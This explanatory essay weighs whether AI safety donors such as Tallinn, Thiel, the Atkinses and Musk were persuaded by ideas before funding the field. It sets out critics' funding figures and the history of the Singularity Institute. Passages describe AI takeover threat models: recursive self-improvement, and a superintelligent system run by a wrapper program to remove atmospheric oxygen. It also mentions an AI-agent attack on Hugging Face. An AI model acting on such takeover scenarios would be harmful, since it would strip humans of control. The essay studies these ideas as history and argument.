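# The argument that AI safety donors were persuaded before they funded

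## The charge that money built AI safety, and the reply that ideas came first

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The work includes running experiments on existing AI models, studying the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, and pressing governments for rules. Much of the money for it has come from a few people with technology fortunes, and critics say that this money created the field. Defenders reply with the persuasion argument, which is that reading and conversation convinced the donors before they gave anything, so the money is an effect of the ideas.

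The worry about losing control of AI is older than today's AI companies. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit formed in 2000 around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, took up the worry in its early years. Brookings, a think tank, points to a public warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers in 2014. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. That May, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence open letter from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

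The largest donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplies the money, and a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), recommends most of the grants. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts the organisation's giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from the couple, though that includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, and Elon Musk also gave early. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave until the exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

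Several of these people gave through or alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its best-known causes include malaria and extreme poverty, and the reasoning extends to AI by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would harm. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an event that killed all eight billion people alive would count like the certain death of 80 million. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, described to Smith much the same reasoning from about ten years ago. The probability looked low, but the stakes looked enormous enough to justify attention to a subject that most people found weird.

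### The charge about donors' money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, has argued in detail that money built AI safety. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's news, she used public grant records to estimate that effective altruist organisations, chiefly Open Philanthropy, had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014. She also reported who funded the two groups behind the open letters: Musk had supplied nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, and Open Philanthropy over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she raised her total to $1.6 billion and described AI safety as a "top-down movement" funded by a few billionaires. She goes furthest in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, where she holds Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried "responsible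 for the proliferation of hundreds of organizations" devoted to the risk of human extinction from AI.

The totals need some care. An endnote in Techdirt explains that the $1.6 billion includes $665 million from a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. That is about two fifths of the whole. The gift arrived in 2021, so it cannot have paid for anything the field did before then, and the figure records what one institute received, whatever it has since spent. Another $780 million or so came from Open Philanthropy under three headings, two of which refer to global catastrophes in general. But the case does not hang on the totals. If one donor supplied nine tenths of the budget of the group that launched a famous letter, that is a serious fact about the letter whether the field as a whole received half a billion dollars or three times as much. (Many who signed the pause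 letter, as Techdirt itself notes, did not believe that AI threatens human existence. They had other worries about it and wanted to draw attention to those.)

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research and gave the charge its best-known name. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports a post in which Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with more than $1 billion behind it. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. On this view, "propaganda money" caused the difference.

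Sacks's claim is different from Weiss-Blatt's and much weaker. She traces organisations to their donors, a link that grant records can confirm. Sacks attributes a whole country's opinions to the same donors. The poll cannot establish that, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which might produce such a gap.

The charge has continued since Sacks left office. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes him as a former official with his own AI political action committee, and quotes the same phrase. The Bull Moose Project, an American campaign group, has raised the figure. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, combines $5.9 billion that effective altruist donors and people around the AI company Anthropic have already deployed with $37.8 billion that they have promised. Promised money cannot have built anything yet, and the report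 covers political and charitable giving at large, so the number has little to do with what made AI safety grow.

In reply, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential and also carries unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. The spokesperson was disputing the picture of Open Philanthropy as a merchant of doom, not the sums or where they came from.

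Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, disputed the charge more directly. He told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map are "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suppose, and that most people who fear AI fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The point about public fears is a good one against Sacks, because if donors had bought public opinion, one would expect the public to share the donors' fears. It has much less force against Weiss-Blatt, because her subject is the organisations.

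Fragmentation is a weaker defence than it looks, because hundreds of groups can disagree and still depend on the same few funders. Moskovitz offered a similar defence in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, saying that effective altruists disagree with one another. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, objected that giving them millions enables all of them. Moskovitz replied that Open Philanthropy gives "particular orgs money to do particular things", but that still means choosing among the groups.

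People friendly to the field have conceded much of this description. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the sympathetic outlet Transformer, says the field's work has traditionally "excluded the public by design". Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and OpenAI called it in the following summer to help analyse an attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. When Smith asked whether organisations such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger answered that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger heads the largest funder and has every reason to think well of philanthropy's effects, but the answer does agree with the critics on a point of fact.

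### Company hype is another matter

A second accusation often accompanies this one, and people often wrongly treat replies to it as replies to both. It holds that AI company executives warn of catastrophe to increase profits or win lighter regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the accusation clearly in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, and argues that AI executives talk up distant catastrophes so that politicians neglect present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and come to believe that only the makers of the technology can control it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen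 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's dangers.

The two charges are hard to reconcile. One is that the industry spreads fear because fear sells, and the other is that wealthy outsiders spread fear that harms the industry, which is why a venture capitalist like Sacks objects. The charges overlap in the case of Anthropic, however. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors there, so some donors to AI safety have also had a stake in a company whose selling point is safety.

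The fullest reply to the hype charge is a chronology. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the researcher Katja Grace recounts her years among people who worried about AI. In 2008 she was writing to Yudkowsky to ask why AI risk deserved a person's career. In 2009, still unconvinced, she stayed for some months with the people who thought it did, and counted about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, with many more commenting on blogs. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic in 2021. Their chief executives could hardly have invented a worry that people were already arguing about before the companies existed.

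Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, add that they told Musk and Sam Altman, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan was foolish. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they also note that Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, did not mention that threat when he addressed Congress in 2023. If the warning were a sales pitch, one would expect Altman to repeat it more often as OpenAI had more to sell. Most heads of the biggest technology companies have not given such warnings. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos in 2018 called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

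All this refutes the claim that companies made the worry up, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they use it. A commenter on Grace's post drew the same distinction, saying that the idea was obviously not "invented" for hype, but that it is harder to deny that anyone is "using" it for hype. Even Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed the power of an existing story than secretly invented one.

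### From company leaders to donors

These replies concern company leaders, whereas the persuasion argument concerns donors. It seems to have no standard statement, and no major funder has argued in general terms that the donors believed first and gave money afterwards. Defenders build the argument by applying Grace's kind of chronology to philanthropists and adding accounts of how donors came to take AI risk seriously. Berger comes closest to stating it for a funder, having told Smith that a philosophical outlook was part of what first drew the organisation to AI safety. Moskovitz told Stratechery about once dismissing the whole worry as "sci-fi".

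Some of the best material for the defence comes from Weiss-Blatt. Her essay in Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Habryka wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had strongly influenced Musk. Weiss-Blatt presents this as evidence of troubling influence, but it also supports the claim that writers without much money influenced very wealthy people, though Habryka is an interested party.

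Set out in full, the persuasion argument has five premises, with a halfway conclusion after the fourth:

1. The donor was not concerned about AI before meeting the ideas.
2. The donor's concern came before the first gift.
3. Reading or conversation produced the concern.
4. The concern produced the gift. (So ideas caused the money.)
5. What caused the money, and not the money itself, explains the field's growth.

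Premise 1 excludes donors who had always feared intelligent machines and then found a charity to match, because the books would deserve little credit in their case. Premise 2 concerns dates and is the easiest to check. It matters because people grow attached to causes they have funded, so a concern that appears only after the first donation may result from giving.

Premises 3 and 4 are causal claims, so showing that donors were persuaded before they gave is not enough to establish them. A donor may read a book about AI risk and give months later because a friend asked. Another may sincerely worry about AI but give mainly to spend time with clever people or to get an early look at promising start-ups. Conversion stories are weak evidence of why donors gave, because they mostly come from the donors or the recipients, often years later, and both have reason to remember the arguments more vividly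 than the social attractions.

Even if the first four premises hold for every donor, premise 5 does not follow. Suppose a retired dentist reads a book about bees and loves it so much that she pays for a hall, twenty hives and a teacher for her town. Ten years later the town has two hundred beekeepers. The book caused the gift, since she would have kept her money without it. But the gift caused most of the beekeepers, so a neighbour would be right to say that the dentist's money made the town a beekeeping town, however sincerely she loves bees. An effect of one thing can still be a cause of another. The first four premises describe only the step from book to gift, so premise 5, which is about the step from gift to beekeepers, needs its own evidence.

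The reply needs evidence about what would have happened with the same ideas but without the money. Berger's answer about Redwood counts against the premise. Grace's headcount of about twenty in 2009 also counts against it to a degree, because it suggests that nine years after the Singularity Institute began, the ideas had attracted few people, at least in that one place. Even that small group does not show what ideas can do alone, since the institute at its centre was a charity that depended on donations.

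Other evidence supports the premise, or at least weakens the link between money and growth. When Grace and her team surveyed AI experts in 2016, the median respondent already gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. In her own history in Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt places the start of the 2023 alarm within months of ChatGPT's release. Progress in the technology is thus a third possible cause of the field's growth, besides the ideas and the money. It might have brought in researchers and other funders even without the present donors, though nobody knows how many or how soon.

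### Three questions to keep apart

Critics and defenders are answering different questions. One is what caused the first donors to give. The other is whether donors' choices decide which ideas, people and organisations grow afterwards. If the dentist had paid for only one design of hive, the town would be full of that design, even if her preference was sincere. Weiss-Blatt's word was "proliferation", which is about growth, so an account of what Tallinn or Musk read does not contradict her. Her grant totals also do not show that the ideas exist because of the grants. A reader can accept both the first four premises and the description "top down", and much of the record may fit both.

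Whether the danger from AI is real is a separate question. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious is no argument against it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about executives, saying that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. They are right, but a donor's sincere conversion is not evidence for the danger either. The history of the funding does affect how much weight to give the people who warn of the danger, because agreement among a hundred organisations is weaker evidence if one funder picked them partly for their views.

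Whether ideas or money came first depends on the particulars of each donor. The first is what the donor believed about AI before meeting the people who worried about it, and when that changed, preferably as shown by something written at the time. The date of the first gift also matters, including small early gifts that later accounts may leave out. It matters, too, who persuaded the donor. If that person also ran the charity that received the money, the persuasion was also fundraising, even if it was sincere. The last is what else the donor stood to gain, such as shares in an AI company, influence over a rival, or a place among people they admired.

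## The Singularity Institute's early donors: the Atkinses, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn

Brian and Sabine Atkins helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute and paid for its first years. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropy chat list, an online discussion group popular with transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond the limits of human biology. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, both men believed that within a few decades people could build an AI able to improve its own design. They set up the institute in Atlanta in July 2000.

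The sums were small. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned, as he told supporters when the arrangement ended (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*). Brian had announced in November 2002 that they could no longer afford it, but stressed that their finances were the only reason and that they still thought the institute well worth helping.

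### An institute that wanted faster AI

The institute that the Atkinses funded, now called MIRI, set out to speed AI up. MIRI says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", and it has little reason to invent this, since it now campaigns for AI development to stop. Yudkowsky gave a reason for the hurry in a message to a mailing list in October 2000, in which he defended donations to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group. He supposed that the group would spend $1 million in all and bring the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people begin to transform the world, four days nearer. He wrote that this would be like saving six lives for every ten dollars. The arithmetic works if about 150,000 people die each day and the Singularity ends death, because four days would then be worth 600,000 lives.

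Another member of the list, Samantha Atkins (not the donor Sabine), objected that the Singularity might destroy billions of lives instead of saving them. Brian Atkins defended Yudkowsky in *Re* (Atkins, 2000), explaining that Yudkowsky always meant a friendly Singularity and complaining about AI researchers "going off and doing clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly. So Brian Atkins had the danger in mind three months after the institute's founding, even while the institute was trying to hurry.

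Accounts differ on when the institute began to focus on the dangers of AI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff date the change to 2005, after staff realised that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cause human extinction. MIRI places the realisation between 2000 and 2003. The earlier dates fit the documents better, because in June 2001 the institute released *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work by Yudkowsky on how to give a machine benevolent goals.

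The institute still planned to build AI after it began to worry about it. In July 2001 it launched a programming language called Flare, designed with a self-improving AI in mind, and shelved it within a year. In 2004 it published a kind of job description for programmers who might build such an AI, and in 2005 it still expected to write the system in C++ or Java. As late as 2011, its staff hoped to assemble a team to build it. The aim seems to have changed gradually from building AI soon to building it safely, and the call for everyone to stop came much later.

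The Atkinses are therefore an awkward first case for the persuasion argument. Before they gave, they believed mainly in an opportunity, though they took the danger seriously. The argument also requires that a worked-out idea existed to persuade them. If MIRI's dates are right, they began giving before much of the idea existed, because Yudkowsky came to see the problem of giving AI human values during roughly the years when they were covering his living costs.

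Yudkowsky might have reached the same view without their help. But in 2002 he told supporters that nobody could realistically do the work part-time, and that he would consider it a failure if he had to take an ordinary job. He was asking for money when he wrote that, which makes it weaker evidence, but a recipient was still saying plainly that the thinking depended on the funding.

The Atkinses' case does not support the critics' argument either. A $24,000 fellowship is far smaller than a billionaire's campaign. Brian Atkins had also spent years on the same chat list as Yudkowsky, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. He seems to have been the one member of a small circle of enthusiasts who had some money.

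When the Atkinses stopped paying, Yudkowsky told supporters where he hoped to find a replacement. He thought most big private foundations were hopeless because they had narrow interests, slow funding cycles and committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He wanted small foundations whose one or two founders could decide quickly and answer to nobody, and he thought individuals were even more likely to give. This explanation for the lack of foundation support flattered him, though it was probably not false. It also gives a mundane reason why rich individuals became so important to the field's finances: an institute with a strange-sounding purpose sought donors who could make decisions on their own.

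The Singularity Institute found enough donors to keep going. A fundraising drive in 2004 raised $35,000 over three months, and in February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived.

### Peter Thiel, the hard case

By the end of the decade the institute's main donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The clearest figures come from Karnofsky (2011), notes of a conversation that February between the institute's staff and Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. The staff told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile of Tallinn, puts the total from Thiel's foundation at $1.6 million, more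 than twice what Tallinn had given the institute by then.

If those rough figures are right, Thiel supplied between a third and a half of the institute's income that year. Without him, it would have taken in less than it spent. Whatever his reasons for giving, his money probably kept the institute from shrinking.

His reasons are harder to make out, partly because a gift to the institute paid for many things, and a donor could have valued nearly all of them without worrying about dangerous AI. In early 2011 the staff were working on the theory of how a machine could keep rewriting its own code without changing its goal. But Yudkowsky was also turning his essays on rational thinking into books, and the president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as diet. A fellows programme brought interesting people to live and work with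 the staff for a few months, and the annual Singularity Summit covered regenerative medicine and robotics as well as AI.

Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. They call DeepMind the first company with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at any mental task. Thiel's investment seems to count against the idea that he feared such AI, but it doesn't settle the question, because Tallinn, who undoubtedly did fear it, also invested in DeepMind.

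The introduction does show that Thiel got more than moral satisfaction from supporting the institute. As an investor, he also gained access to people who knew which AI start-ups were forming. He was already the institute's lead donor when Yudkowsky made the introduction, so this particular opportunity cannot explain his first gift, but it might explain why he maintained the connection.

In Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a podcast recorded early in the coronavirus pandemic, Tallinn recalled that one of his first meetings about existential risk (the risk of humanity's extinction or permanent ruin) was with Thiel. Tallinn had brought a list of things he might do, with recruiting other wealthy people near the top. Thiel told him there was no point in talking to them. Thiel seems to have taken the project seriously enough to discuss tactics, but his advice doesn't show whether he expected such a catastrophe.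 Tallinn was also describing the meeting from memory, about a decade later.

Somebody who gives $250,000 in a year to a charity for friendly AI very likely thinks the worry about AI has some merit. But someone might also give that much because he wanted the Singularity to come, or because he enjoyed the company of clever heretics. The size of the gifts does not show which motive Thiel had, or when any change of mind happened. It is therefore unproven that Thiel was persuaded before he gave, which is a real gap in the argument because he was then the institute's largest donor.

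### Tallinn's year of reading

Tallinn's story is much better documented, and it fits the persuasion argument more closely than any other early donor's. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer with a background in physics, had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005 and was looking for something to do. Popular Science reports that in 2007 he came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years with the arrival of superintelligence.

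The essay hooked Tallinn. He found that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts, and he wrote a program to collect them, put them in chronological order and format them for his iPhone. He spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers. He wrote that he agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence "is one of the top tasks for humanity", and that he wanted to help.

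Soon afterwards Tallinn flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings and met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, where they talked for four hours. Yudkowsky remembers being struck that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood" the ideas in detail. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

Some accounts date Tallinn's conversion to 2007 and others to 2009, and each is probably partly right. He found the essay in 2007 and met its author in Millbrae two years later. Popular Science's reporter describes dining with Tallinn in Cambridge nine years after that meeting, when Tallinn was 46. He was born in 1972, so the dinner took place around 2018 and the meeting in 2009. His year of reading fits between finding the essay and the meeting, perhaps with some delay before or after it.

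DeepMind may well have sharpened Tallinn's worry about AI, but it is very unlikely to have started it. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his fear to his experience as an early investor in the company. But DeepMind did not exist until 2010, and Tallinn gave a different account nine years before Kahn's article. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call and follow-up emails that he corrected himself, he said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. If Kahn's version were true, the persuasion argument would lose its best case, because Tallinn would have been persuaded by seeing inside an AI company rather than by the essays.

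Before or around the time he became a regular supporter, Tallinn also looked for reasons to think Yudkowsky was wrong. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal and had not found one. They offered this as an endorsement, so they had reason to present it favorably. A few days of conversations in one region is also a limited test of such a large claim. Still, most people who want an excuse to join a group don't seek out arguments against it.

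Tallinn's case fits the argument's premises well. He was not worried about AI before he encountered the ideas, at least by his own account from 2011. He stated his agreement in writing before he gave any money, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on later recollection. He had also read alone for a year before he met Yudkowsky, which gave the arguments time to persuade him before anyone could charm him. The evidence is weakest on whether his concern led him to give. Tallinn was rich, had free time and, according to Popular Science, got a sense of purpose from meeting Yudkowsky. Those things may have helped move him from agreeing to donating, and $5,000 was not much money for him. But he had little else to gain from a small charity in 2009.

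Karnofsky accepted much the same danger as one of the institute's donors, but this did not lead him to support it. He told the staff in 2011 that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence. He still would not recommend donating, because he doubted that this team was doing anything useful about the threat.

Earlier donations also complicate Tallinn's case. Yudkowsky was an employee of the institute, and MIRI describes the long series of blog posts he began in 2006 as part of his efforts to build a field. The essay that first interested Tallinn may owe nothing to donors, but Yudkowsky wrote many of the thousand pieces that followed it while on a donor-funded salary. So ideas did lead Tallinn to donate, but earlier donors had helped fund the writing through which he encountered them.

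### The argument that convinced him

The main argument Tallinn took from his reading was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Designing an AI takes intelligence. Once people have built a system that is better at it than they are, that system can work on its own source code and hardware, and the improved version will be even better at finding the next improvement.

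The speed of the process depends on how quickly the system gets better at finding improvements and how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that the first redesign takes a year and that each version works twice as fast as the one before. The second redesign takes six months, the third takes three, and all the redesigns after the first fit within one more year, however many there are. Now suppose that each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last. Every redesign then takes a year, and people have time to notice what is happening. The frightening version of the argument depends on the system's ability to find improvements growing faster than the difficulty of finding them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted a dispute about this possibility that the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had conducted on a blog in late 2008, between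 Tallinn's discovery of the essay and the meeting in Millbrae.

Tallinn also argued to Karnofsky that the danger of a sudden leap in machine intelligence lay in its side effects. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning them any harm, by being cleverer and wanting other things. If a machine were to us as we are to insects, he found it hard to imagine the world staying as it was. Nor could anyone correct a mistake, because such a leap would be impossible to steer or reverse. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", which he said made him think like a patient with a terminal illness, who would not refuse to look for a cure because it might be too early to start.

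Karnofsky challenged what seemed the weakest point in the argument, the assumption that a superintelligent system would act at all. He suggested that it might work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and leaves the driving to the user. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered this scenario, and a day later he replied with three cases. If the system is too weak to predict the effects of changing its own code, nothing dramatic has happened. If it can predict them and makes the changes, the loop of self-improvement begins. If it could improve itself but refrains, the situation is unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial program that repeatedly queries it for instructions and carries them out. His example was a program that queries the system for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

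Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power, and the institute's research would do little about that. Tallinn conceded that the research would probably not help much once such a system existed, but he thought it might make it more likely that someone would build a friendly AI before then.

Karnofsky also doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He noted that humans had written most of the useful superhuman programs by hand. That observation is now out of date, and Campos and Schiff point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that went from playing Go poorly to playing well above world-champion level after a few dozen hours of training. But Go has fixed rules, and Karnofsky had allowed that learning could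 work in such cases.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was on the same call and raised a more general doubt. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that the steps meant to defuse it would set it off. None of these objections refutes Tallinn's position, and several of them count more against the institute's research than against the claim that AI is dangerous.

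How Tallinn argued matters more to the persuasion argument than whether he was right. He answered objections that were new to him, conceded points on some, and rebuilt one of his three cases when Karnofsky found it ambiguous. Someone who had adopted the cause mainly for the company of its supporters would probably have done less of this. Tallinn has also kept to the argument. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he called for a moratorium on training further AI models, on the grounds that they could begin improving their own capabilities without human intervention.

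### Tallinn's money and his standing

Tallinn has given far more since the $5,000 cheque. In 2020 he publicly committed to give a minimum amount in each of the next five years, tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 the minimum was 20,000 ether at that year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported that his donations had funded $51 million of grants that year and another $2 million of administration and software. He gave more than $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of his giving. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports that he has helped direct about $150 million through the fund to more than 300 projects. In 2011 he had told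 Karnofsky that he knew of between two and five research groups that took AI safety seriously.

At first the institute was short of credibility, and needed that from Tallinn more than money. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding, and Tallinn agreed that they seemed to have enough for what they were doing. When Karnofsky complained that impressive people spoke at their events but rarely endorsed the mission, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel, whose support had evidently not won him over, but he hadn't known about Tallinn, and said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

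Karnofsky wanted to know why a successful engineer had looked for a rebuttal and ended up convinced. His interest had nothing to do with money for GiveWell. A donor's standing can thus spread an idea independently of the donor's money, though people may hear of the donor only because of a gift.

The conversation did not persuade Karnofsky, at least at the time. In remarks quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he praised Tallinn's thoughtfulness but said he still disagreed with how the institute thought about friendly AI. He attributed their differences to philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and to hunches about how people would use AI. Hardly any concerned computer science, the subject on which Tallinn had the most authority.

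Tallinn had more success with Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge. Price seems to have taken the risk seriously partly because Tallinn, a practical software engineer, did. In 2012 they and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there, with close to $200,000 of Tallinn's money. This is less clear evidence of the power of standing than Karnofsky's case, because Tallinn brought money as well as his reputation, and Price needed money to open a centre.

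The centre made the subject more respectable. Its twenty or so researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons, which Tallinn described to Popular Science as "gateway drugs". People would come because they worried about something familiar, and he hoped they would stay because they had come to fear superintelligence. By then Tallinn was using both his money and his name to persuade others of the danger, as Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him.

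Tallinn made slow progress in persuading others. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he recalled that AI researchers had been very dismissive of the danger when he started, though the younger ones had since come round. He did much worse with the rich. He ignored Thiel's advice and, by his own estimate on the Manifold podcast, talked to about a thousand billionaires, with very little success. The number must be rough, but even a hundred conversations with so little result would be a striking failure for someone who shared his listeners' background and knew the arguments thoroughly. Hearing the case for AI risk from a peer is plainly not enough to make a wealthy person give. Tallinn himself had come to the subject by choice and read about it for most of a year. He named two very rich people who did take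 up the cause, Musk and Moskovitz, but said they had become interested "completely independently of me".

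## Elon Musk: conversations, a book and a $10 million gift

Elon Musk's worry about AI seems to have begun in 2012, over lunch with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The two had met at a conference run by Peter Thiel's investment fund. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Musk explained his plan to settle Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of that danger, and it left him speechless.

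Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson gives much the same account. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Musk is silent for almost a minute, decides that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invests $5 million in DeepMind so that he can monitor it.

If these accounts are right, Musk learned of the danger from Hassabis, who also wanted his money. Hassabis's young company depended on investors, and the warning helped him gain one. The Singularity Institute's circle also played an indirect part, since Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to Thiel and that connection led Hassabis to Musk. Tallinn may well be right that he had no influence on Musk's interest, but people he knew probably did.

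### What Musk said at the time

Every account of the lunch was given about ten years later. Musk's own is in Musk (2024), *Complaint*, which opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI and states that the conversation made him "increasingly concerned". His account adds little independent support because his lawyers followed Isaacson's article closely, in places almost word for word.

The records from 2014 are better. Musk told CNBC on 17 June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI start-up, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on". He said he was not after a return, as Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*, though he did make money on DeepMind when Google bought it. Emerj, an AI research firm that compiled a dated list of Musk's statements on the subject, records that he answered "I don't know" when the hosts asked what could be done about the danger.

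That interview took place seven months before Musk's first known gift to AI safety, so his concern came before the gift. It is less certain that his concern began only after he met Hassabis. In October 2015 he recalled deciding in college that AI was one of five fields that would most affect humanity, along with genetics, the internet, sustainable energy and settling other planets. But a student can think a technology is important without fearing it, and he looked forward to most of the things on his list.

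Musk's arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, are harder to date. The best-known one happened at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Musk said that intelligent machines might wipe out humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Isaacson places the party in 2013, as does Musk's complaint. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it in July 2015.

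The later date is more likely. Isaacson's order of events looks unreliable for this period, because he also seems to place the only meeting of DeepMind's safety council before May 2015, while Metz and colleagues date it to 14 August. Musk has also said that the insult led him to start OpenAI, which makes more sense if the two events were weeks apart rather than two years. An argument in July 2015 could not have caused a gift made that January. The two men had probably argued before, though, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the subject "almost obsessively" in late-night talks with Page from 2012 on.

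By the end of 2013 Musk had a more practical dispute with Page. He heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind, and he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a call with Hassabis. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". They failed, and the sale became public in January 2014. This account also comes from years later, but if it is accurate, Musk already worried about who would control AI as well as what AI might do.

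### The book and the letter

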